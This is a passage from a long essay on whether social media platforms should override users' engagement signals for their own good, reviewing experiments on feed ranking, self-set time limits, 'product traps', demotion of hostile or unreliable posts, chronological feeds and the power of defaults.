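Gripping posts are often better posts too. Suppose that v starts at 1.5 when p is 0 and rises linearly with moreishness, reaching 1.7 when p is 0.5. The considered value then climbs from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, drops back to 5 at p = 0.75 and reaches zero when p is just under 0.9, with sessions of almost 19 posts. Up to p = 0.5, a platform that pursued engagement would also benefit its users. The model therefore doesn't count against engagement ranking as such, but it implies that a platform needs information besides engagement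 to know when to stop making its feed more moreish.

The platform in this model is designed only to make its users happy, not to make a profit. It fails them because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if the plug-in learned only from clicks.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p for any real platform, so their model shows that engagement can diverge from what users value on reflection, but not how often it does. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They acknowledge this choice, which critics of behavioural economics dispute.

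### What Twitter users said about their tweets

One way to test whether engagement matches what people value on reflection is to ask them about the posts a ranking picked for them. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets, about twenty, in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

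Users rated the tweets from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, a very small difference compared with how widely the ratings varied. They rated the political tweets that the ranking picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so time spent did not closely match which tweets people preferred.

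Anger may be part of the reason. Participants rated the writers of political tweets in the engagement ranking as 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. Participants also came away angrier themselves, by 0.37 standard deviations.

These results only partly support Meta's explanation of the Instagram limit. They suggest that engagement is a poor guide to which political posts people want, and Instagram was recommending posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow. But Milli and colleagues compared two selections of political tweets, so their experiment doesn't show that people wanted fewer political tweets overall. A platform could respond to the same evidence by recommending calmer political posts.

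The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by people's answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. Most of the drop in partisanship, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

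Asking users what they want may not make them more open-minded. The participants' preference for their own side seems to be partly deliberate, so a platform that showed them more of their opponents' tweets for their own good would be overriding what they said. Milli and colleagues also tried a gentler variant, which used hostility towards the other side only to break ties between tweets that a person had rated equally. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, and it applied the researchers' judgment only where participants had expressed no preference.

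The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a platform with a larger pool might find civil posts by political opponents that people would welcome. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. A quick answer about the fifteenth tweet in a row may not be a considered preference, and people may say they want what they think they should want.

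### Limits that people set for themselves

Restricting one's own phone is better evidence of what one wants than telling a researcher, because it has consequences. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had smartphones. Some were given a tool for setting daily time limits on individual apps, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, yet they spent about 16% less time than the control group on the tracked apps, which included Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Setting a limit for the next day makes sense only for people who expect to want something different by then.

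Allcott and colleagues paid another group to use the apps less for three weeks. The group kept using them less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

That is a large share, and it supports the idea that users have something like an impulsive self. But by the same estimate, more than two-thirds of use has other causes, so a platform that dismissed all engagement as compulsion would be wrong about most of it. Because the experiment measured how long people used apps, not which posts they looked at, it is better evidence for time limits that people can set themselves than for any particular way of ranking a feed.

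### Users who wish a platform did not exist

People can also use something they dislike without any lapse of self-control. In an experiment reported in *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it to a student only if it was at least as much as she had said she needed. A student who overstated her price therefore risked missing an offer she would have accepted.

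The researchers then repeated the question, this time supposing that they would also ask the other participants at her university to deactivate. Finally, they asked what she would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants there deactivate, including her. The table shows the average answers.

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
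| The student, while others are asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants (nonusers' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report the experiment and observe that the standard economic measure of welfare assumes other people's use stays the same. By that measure students benefit from the platforms, but the result turns negative once the effect on nonusers is included. Cass Sunstein calls such goods "product traps", according to the UBS Center's *Why we choose what we do not want* (2026).

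Averages hide disagreement among users. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's existence on campus, compared with 46% of Instagram users. But when asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Whether most users of either app want it gone therefore depends on how the question is asked. The answers don't seem to reflect a general dislike of technology, since only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, the app used for comparison.

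Among people who use a platform but wish it did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok named the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. In the two-selves model, *W* has fallen, because an evening away from the app is worth less when everyone else is on it. A student in this position may be using TikTok deliberately. Her use shows that she prefers to be on TikTok while her friends are there, but it can't show whether she would prefer that none of them were.

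This gives a non-paternalistic reason for common rules. A rule that applied to everyone would give this student an outcome she already prefers but can't bring about alone, so it would not be correcting her judgment about her own good. Mill made the same point about working hours in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). If all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day, but each gains by working ten when the others work nine, they may need a law to get what they want.

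A common rule would also bind students who are glad that TikTok exists, and only harm to others could justify restricting them. Missing out may not be that kind of harm. Someone who doesn't drink may feel lonely because all her friends are at the pub, but few people would say that the friends have wronged her. Economists count any effect on a bystander's well-being, whereas Mill thought only some of these effects could justify interference.

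A rule is easier to justify when it targets a design feature and leaves people free to meet online. Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting features that make the fear of missing out worse. One candidate might be posts that vanish after a day, since anyone who checks the app once a week will miss most of them.

The experiment provides little evidence about demoting false stories or filtering out politics. The students put a price on the absence of a whole platform for four weeks, and a person can wish that TikTok did not exist without objecting to the order of her feed. They were also all in college, where people may mind being left out more than they do at 45.

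### Is there a true preference to find?

In the two-selves model, a user has fixed, considered preferences that impulse obscures. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that such preferences generally exist. They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and so think they can discover what the person really wants by correcting for the errors the shell causes.

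A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, she might still want whichever she saw first, because good reasoning doesn't require her to have a single ranking of desserts regardless of how they look that day. Many behavioural economists would say that one of her choices is a mistake, but if she has no such ranking, correcting her errors won't reveal one.

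The Daily Economy's *Adam Smith and Problems with the New Paternalism* makes a related complaint about the standard, saying it is unclear what "complete self-control" or unlimited cognitive ability would mean for a human being.

A woman might read long articles about housing policy in her feed over breakfast and watch football clips in bed. She may regard both habits as her own. If the platform ranked the articles higher at night because it assumed they represent her true self, it would be making up a preference for her.

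The objection has less force when the user herself says that something has gone wrong. If she sets a 20-minute limit in the morning because she was annoyed with herself the night before, we can see the conflict without imagining a perfectly rational version of her. A critic can still ask why her choice at 9 a.m. should override her wish to lift the limit at 11 p.m. But she chose the limit herself and can change it the next day, which is a good reason to offer her the tool and make it work properly. This doesn't give the platform authority to decide which of her conflicting wishes to follow.

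In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise research on recommender systems, the software that picks and ranks items for users. Researchers in this field commonly say that a system estimates people's preferences and uses them to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck argue that this description justifies recommenders by their benefits to users, but that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. In their view, the field relies on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

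The common justification works only if people's choices reveal their preferences and satisfying those preferences makes them better off. The experiments with Twitter and phone users mainly test the first assumption. The second can fail even when a preference is sincere and considered. For example, someone may want to read every report about a distant war because she thinks a citizen should, even though it ruins her sleep, because she has aims besides her own welfare.

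A platform can also help create the preferences it claims to discover. If it predicts that a man will like videos about knives and shows him little else for a month, he may well come to like them. His clicks, and perhaps his survey answers, would then confirm the prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues escape part of the criticism because they state their assumption that welfare is whatever the reflective self values. That makes their model coherent, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. For a dispute about paternalism, though, the second link may matter less than Khosrowi and Beck's argument suggests. A platform that shows the woman her war reports respects her even if it does nothing for her welfare. Someone who hides them to help her sleep needs to know that sleep would be good for her, and also needs to justify hiding them when she didn't ask for that.

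### The charge of hidden paternalism

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank sceptical of much platform regulation, argues that claims about exploited users hide a paternalist assumption. ICLE's *The Hidden Premise* responds to an Economist essay by Marie Potel-Saville, a former competition lawyer. She argued that infinite scroll and similar designs exploit people's minds and undermine the market, and that platforms should have to prove a product is not "predatory by design" before releasing it. ICLE accepts that such critics often start from a real phenomenon, but objects that they then call it a market failure, conflate distinct problems, and offer no principle for limiting intervention.

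Heavy use alone doesn't show that a market has failed. A critic who infers market failure from heavy use has to assume that people would be better off using the product less, which is a judgment about what is good for them. If the critic presents that judgment as a finding about markets, readers may not notice that they could dispute it.

Radic (2026), in *If at First Consumers Don't Switch, Regulate Again*, complains that in debates over the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on large platforms, people's choices count as evidence only when they favour more regulation. Mozilla reported that people had picked its Firefox browser more than 6 million times on the choice screens the law requires, and supporters took this as proof that the law worked. When fewer than 1% of Meta's users took up a paid ad-free subscription, critics said Meta had priced it to deny people a real choice. Radic adds that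 hardly anyone considers whether informed people simply prefer what they have.

The two cases could justify different readings, since picking a browser is free and the subscription cost money. But the danger is real, and economic theory shows how much can depend on the reading. *Optimal Paternalistic Regulation of Markets* (Combe and Le Yaouanq, 2026) models a planner who disagrees with buyers about what a good is worth to them. If the planner still thinks that the keenest buyers gain the most, a tax is the best policy. If the planner takes keenness as a sign of bias, a product's popularity counts as evidence against it, and the best policy can be a limit or an outright ban.

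A fair test of this evidence is whether it could have come out the other way. Milli and colleagues' survey passes because users could have said they loved the political tweets that the engagement ranking picked. Across all tweets, their answers did slightly favour that ranking. Bursztyn and colleagues' study also passes, because the students could have valued Instagram as they valued Maps.

Radic's complaint also applies to people who prefer surveys to clicks. Someone who trusts Twitter users when they reject angry tweets, but not when they reject tweets by their opponents, is no longer relying on what users say they want. She may have another good reason, such as the health of public debate, but she should state it.

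### Asking or overriding

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) sorts responses to research on human error into three camps. Coercive paternalists think the findings greatly strengthen the case for mandates and bans, libertarian paternalists favour nudges such as warnings and automatic enrolment, and antipaternalists resist both conclusions. The philosopher Sarah Conly is a coercive paternalist. In the Jacobin interview *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?* (2026), she argues that society may restrict liberty to protect people from their own destructive choices more often than they usually think.

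The experiments on social media don't support going that far. Each compares people's behaviour with something else they said or did. Milli and colleagues used survey answers, Allcott and colleagues used limits people set for themselves, and Bursztyn and colleagues used prices students named. Such comparisons can show that clicks are a bad guide to what a person would say she wants on reflection, but not that what she would then say she wants is bad for her, because her own view is the standard. Conly needs a further premise about what is good for people, and she would have to defend it on other grounds.

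The evidence gives platforms good reason to ask users what they think of their feeds, and to give the answers more weight than clicks when the two conflict. There are separate questions about how well the tools for doing this work and whether rankings designed to reduce harm succeed.

*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) found that people underestimate how much they would gain from a better algorithm. For each extra dollar of estimated gain, they were willing to pay only 15 cents more. Asking people about posts they have just seen may therefore be more useful than asking them to choose between algorithms in the abstract.

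Most users will never answer a survey, but the platform still has to show them something. It can estimate their answers from those of similar people who did respond. Each estimate is a guess, but it is an attempt to find out what the user wants, and the platform can drop it as soon as the user corrects it. Platforms should make correction easier when they are less certain of the estimate.

On Instagram, this would justify showing fewer political recommendations to a user who has asked for that. It could also justify a provisional limit for a user who hasn't stated a preference, if Meta had good evidence that most people like her would want one. But once a user has said she wants political posts, other people's regret about clicking on them is no reason to keep them from her.

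## Do protective rankings lead to better outcomes?

A platform that demotes posts for its users' good needs evidence that doing so helps them. Researchers have tested this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen people and comparing them with people whose feeds stayed the same. They often measure affective polarisation, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. Participants typically rate the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The most successful rankings made people slightly less hostile, but there is little evidence that they liked their feeds more.

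### Demoting partisan hostility on X

A platform can easily count clicks, but it needs another way to recognise posts that set people against each other. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) started with eight attitudes that political scientists consider bad for democracy, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. They turned their definitions of these attitudes into instructions for human raters, and then into questions for the language model GPT-4. The model's scores agreed fairly closely with the human raters' scores (a correlation of 0.75).

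The researchers first used the human scores to re-rank a prepared feed of political posts and tested it on 1,380 American partisans. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, demoting the worst posts reduced hostility by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them with other posts reduced it by 0.20. The researchers reported no such reduction for warning labels. A second test, with GPT-4's scores and 558 people, again found a reduction of 0.25 from demotion. Engagement and satisfaction did not fall, and participants did not see the demotions as a threat to free speech. But the feed was not their own, so they had little reason to miss anything.

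*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to people's own feeds. The journal Science published the study in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans used a browser extension for ten days. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. It then gave each political post one point for each of the eight attitudes the post expressed, and counted posts with four or more points as hostile. One experiment, with 727 people, tested the effect of demoting hostile posts. The other, with 529, tested the effect of adding more of them. Each had its own control group.

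The extension moved a post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 dropped 150 places. The median participant looked at 94 posts a day and would probably never have reached it. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%.

Afterwards, people in the demotion group rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day cooled people's feelings toward the other party by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Demotion also reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4, as measured by short surveys inside the feed.

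The emotional effects were gone by the final survey. Demotion didn't make people calmer or more excited at any point, and it had no significant effect on other attitudes such as support for partisan violence. Time on X, reposts and likes didn't change significantly either. About 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, and the figure was much the same whether or not the extension had changed their feeds. Participants had agreed to take part and received $20. If X made the same change for everyone, most users would probably be just as unaware of it, and they would not have agreed to it.

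### Five rankings on three platforms

A larger and much longer experiment compared several rankings. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for ranking designs, picked three entries and added two designs of their own. They tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their usual feeds as a control group.

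| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on partisan hostility (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
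| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on matching topics from 95 credible outlets | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of hostility to the 49th. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party, which loyal members might not consider an improvement.

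The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Adding news did not make people better informed. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Most of that decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and challenges to people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued.

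The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team announced the results in a post titled *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The title fits X, where people spent about 19 seconds more per day, better than Facebook and Reddit, where they spent 22 and 12 seconds less. Still, a platform could probably accept a loss of 22 seconds.

In the prepared feed, Jia and colleagues' demotion changed hostility by 0.25 standard deviations, about six times as much as the most similar ranking in the challenge. But the two studies measured hostility differently, and the challenge could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because friends would share calmer posts and creators would have a reason to write them. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to phrase their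 attacks in compassionate language. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't show which would happen.

Other recent experiments with different aims also had some success. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a field experiment on Bluesky, where researchers could control the ranking. Their ranking gave people a more accurate picture of what others consider normal without making the platform less enjoyable. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a test of two more rankings. One sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer to agreement, while the other made their factual judgments more accurate. A platform trying to improve outcomes may therefore have to decide whether agreement or accuracy matters more.

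### Demoting unreliable sources

Demoting falsehoods has a weaker record. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that removing most posts from untrustworthy sources during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect. According to UTS, the researchers tracked ten outcomes on each platform among nearly 16,000 people, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell them from true ones. There was no measurable effect even among those who saw the most posts from such sources, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

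These sources made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, they supplied about 60% of the political and social posts from pages and groups. Demoting these sources could greatly change the feeds of a small minority, though most users would hardly notice. That minority might benefit most if the demotion worked, but they may also be the most likely to object, since many probably chose to follow those pages.

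*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports another experiment from the same research project, which tried to weaken echo chambers. For three months, researchers showed 23,377 people about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The participants also saw less uncivil language and more content from sources with opposing politics. Their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, which included hostility and belief in false claims.

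These experiments lasted about three months, and people get political information from many other places. The experiments show that one source of exposure made little difference in one election, but they don't show that falsehoods are harmless. Meta can't easily repeat the test in the United States because it ended the fact-checking there that identified the untrustworthy sources.

### Why removing the ranking does not protect users

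Some critics of engagement ranking would prefer a feed with no ranking at all, which the 2020 project also tested. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the ranked one. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part.

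People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The change therefore cut their time by about a fifth. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

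The feed's contents changed in both directions. This table applies the changes that the Center reports to the average Facebook feed.

| Kind of post on Facebook | Ranked feed, per 100 posts | Chronological feed, per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5 | about 15.6 |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6 | about 4.4 |
| Uncivil | 3.2 | about 1.8 |

On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content also increased, but uncivil content did not fall. Political knowledge, hostility between parties and disagreement over issues did not change significantly on either platform.

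A ranked feed promotes posts that people react to and demotes sources the platform distrusts. Switching to chronological order removes both adjustments. Losing the promotion probably explains why people on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts, and losing the demotion probably explains why they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Someone who switches because she wants less anger and fewer falsehoods would get only the first.

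Facebook's ranked feed also contained unusually few untrustworthy posts during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed in that period. They estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24%. If the changes caused all of that drop and applied throughout the experiment, an ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 3.4 untrustworthy posts per 100, compared with 4.4 in the chronological feed. Even under these assumptions, which favor the chronological feed, it would have had about 28% more untrustworthy posts than the ranked feed, rather than 69% more.

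A switch to chronological order can also come too late to undo the effects of a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed hostility between parties.

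One likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If this explanation is right, a user who turns off the ranking will still see posts from accounts it led her to follow. A protective default might therefore help new users more than people who have spent years choosing whom to follow.

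Australia's government plans to make ranked feeds opt-in, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that switching to a chronological feed reduced retweets on average but increased them in about a third of the months. This suggests that engagement does not always fall in a chronological feed, as platforms say it does. If Australians do spend less time scrolling, that may be a benefit in itself, but the 2020 results give no reason to expect that they will also see fewer falsehoods.

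### Who bears the costs?

A system that demotes posts will misclassify some of them. Piccardi and colleagues' extension had to identify political posts before scoring them. On 300 posts labelled by people, about 8% of the posts it identified as political were not, and it missed nearly 10% of the political posts.

Judging hostility is harder. One of the eight attitudes is a biased view of politicised facts, which, under the model's instructions, may include discussing a controversial issue from a particular political stance, as most opinion columns do. The four-point threshold should spare most ordinary opinions, but suppose a woman writes a furious and accurate post about the other party closing polling stations in her town. If she adds that nobody should work with such people or have them round for dinner, the post could easily reach four points, and her neighbours might never learn about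 the closures from her.

The system also flagged about 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% in Democrats'. The posts themselves may account for the difference. Even so, a platform that adopted this ranking would demote a larger share of political posts for Republicans, and might struggle to convince them that it was acting for their good.

Mistakes in applying a rule can harm the people it is meant to protect. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which members of minority groups described racist language used against them, and platforms mistook their posts for hate speech.

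Publishers can also lose readers, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports for news on Facebook. One of the challenge's rankings added news from an approved list of 95 outlets, which helps those outlets but not small publishers such as the village newsletter that Click-Gap might have demoted.

Measures that are too blunt can remove content that is useful to readers. In another of the 2020 experiments, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, but it also cut political news by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Reshares had carried more content from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Iyer notes that the loss of knowledge was not statistically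 clear once the researchers adjusted the results to represent Facebook users in general.

### What a benefit can justify

Most of the measured benefits are not obviously benefits to the user. In the challenge, people became slightly less hostile, but their own experience of the platforms got slightly worse. If less hostility is good mainly because it helps democracy function, users are getting a slightly worse experience for the sake of other citizens. That may be a good reason to adopt the ranking, but it isn't a paternalist one. The fall in anger that Piccardi and colleagues recorded is better evidence for a paternalist, because being less angry is plausibly good for the user. However, that effect had faded by the final survey, and people in the challenge showed no improvement in well-being over a longer period.

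The small size of the effects also matters more to a paternalist than to someone concerned with public life. A shift of one or two degrees across a hundred million people might make a close election a little less bitter, even if none of them could feel it. A paternalist can't add up gains across users in this way, because she has to justify the interference to each user by that user's own good. A gain too small to notice could justify an interference that is also too small to notice, but it is a poor reason to move a post the user was hoping to read down 150 places.

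It is also unclear how long the gains would last. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, and the challenge ran its final survey while the rankings were still in use. A platform could keep such a ranking indefinitely, but it could also drop it. Bagchi and colleagues note that some Facebook employees say the company withdrew its emergency measures for the sake of growth.

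If demoting posts does nothing for users, nobody can defend it as being for their own good. But evidence that it benefits them isn't enough to justify it, because that doesn't establish who may make the decision. A woman whose flatmate rearranges her bookshelf so that she picks up better novels can reasonably tell him to leave her books alone, even if he is right about the novels. The extension that improved people's feelings towards the other party by demoting posts could also worsen them by adding posts, and whoever controls a ranking can do either.

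## How much does a default decide?

Whoever controls a ranking also decides what happens to people who never open their settings. The fewer people change a default they dislike, the more the platform has in effect chosen for them. Studies of pensions, shopping and health care find that defaults usually have a large influence, though the size varies widely. Company documents from American lawsuits suggest that social media defaults can be unusually persistent.

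### Why people stick with a default

Suppose an app starts hiding posts about diets, and a user who enjoys them leaves the filter on. She may not know it exists, or she may know and never get round to looking for the switch. She may take the filter as advice and assume the company had a good reason for it. Or she may now see the filtered feed as normal, so that turning the filter off feels like taking a risk.

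*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) tested three of these explanations: effort, implied advice and the pull of the status quo. Two coders rated how far each explanation probably applied to each of 58 sets of results. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to carry advice or to reflect the existing state of affairs. Effort made no measurable difference, but few experiments make switching much harder. Governments sometimes do. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

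A default's influence as implied advice depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. If users suspect a company of political bias, its filter may therefore persuade few of them, though it will still affect anyone who hasn't noticed it.

Inattention is harder to study, because people in an experiment usually have the choice in front of them, while a user who has never heard of a setting spends no time deciding about it. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) approaches inattention by looking at how long people take to decide. In four experiments, defaults had more influence on quick decisions and little or no advantage when people took longer.

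A platform's records don't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who keeps a filter because she trusts the company's judgment has at least considered it, while someone who doesn't know it exists has not, but the records show the same unchanged setting for both.

### The average effect and the dispute over it

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices involving about 74,000 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. If 40 people in 100 would opt in to something, about 67 would end up with it if it were the default.

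The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults had more influence on purchases and less on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people have weaker preferences about what they buy than about the environment.

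The average may also be too high. Striking results are easier to publish than null ones, so published studies can make any method look more effective than it is. Researchers have publicly disputed how much this publication bias affects the evidence on nudges, the wider family of methods that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for missing results in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used a different correction in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and estimated an average of about zero.

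Neither figure is an estimate for defaults. Mertens and colleagues classed defaults as "decision structure" nudges, according to *How well do nudges work*, a summary of their work. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced the average for that class from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from 0 to 0.43. With that correction, the data fitted an average of zero about as well as a positive one. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. Both versions of the analysis favoured no average effect for nudges that only provide information.

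Critics also questioned the point of averaging such different studies. The blog Data Colada called the average effect of nudging meaningless, and Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation between studies is an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero average to the assumption in both corrections that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so a curve centred on zero fits them only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may have tiny positive effects and a few large ones, but the published data can't settle which explanation is true.

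Replication Index estimates effects in the expected direction at 0.37, with a wide margin of error. This estimate excludes nudges that backfired, so it can't be used to predict the average effect of a new nudge. But it does make it hard to believe that nudges never work.

Jachimowicz and colleagues' own test for missing studies suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, and filling the gaps raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Large effects in ordinary life are more reassuring. According to *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009), automatic enrolment in American workplace pensions can raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points. At first, about three-quarters of those enrolled keep both the default contribution and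 the default investments. This evidence suggests that defaults can have very large effects, and that an average from other fields is a poor forecast of any particular default's effect.

According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge's influence also depends on whether it favours something the person already wanted, but not on whether she is told about the nudge. So a user who cares about politics should be hard to steer away from it. But she can resist only if she can see the alternative. People in experiments usually can, whereas a filtered feed doesn't show her what it has left out.

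### Optional tools that almost nobody uses

Platforms know how often people change their settings but seldom publish the figures. Some figures have become public through American lawsuits over harm to young users. In *Measuring Risk*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compare the safety tools that Meta and TikTok described to EU regulators with internal data on how many people used them. Most of the documents come from the plaintiffs' filings and expert witnesses, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence.

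| Tool | Starts on or off | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily screen-time limit | On | 77–91% of users |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | Off | About 1.5% of users |
| TikTok sleep reminders | Off | 0.7–1.8% of users |
| Instagram "Take a Break" reminders | Off | 0.4% of teenagers |

The TikTok figures cover January 2024 to January 2025. They don't isolate the effect of the default, because the tools do different things and some people may want a daily limit but no sleep reminder. But a lack of interest can't explain the whole gap, because between 20% and 59% of users in TikTok's own research said they wanted more tools for managing their time.

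Few users turned on breaks, partly because only 37% knew that such tools existed. But even among those who knew, at most about one in 25 had turned breaks on. One of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to change the settings.

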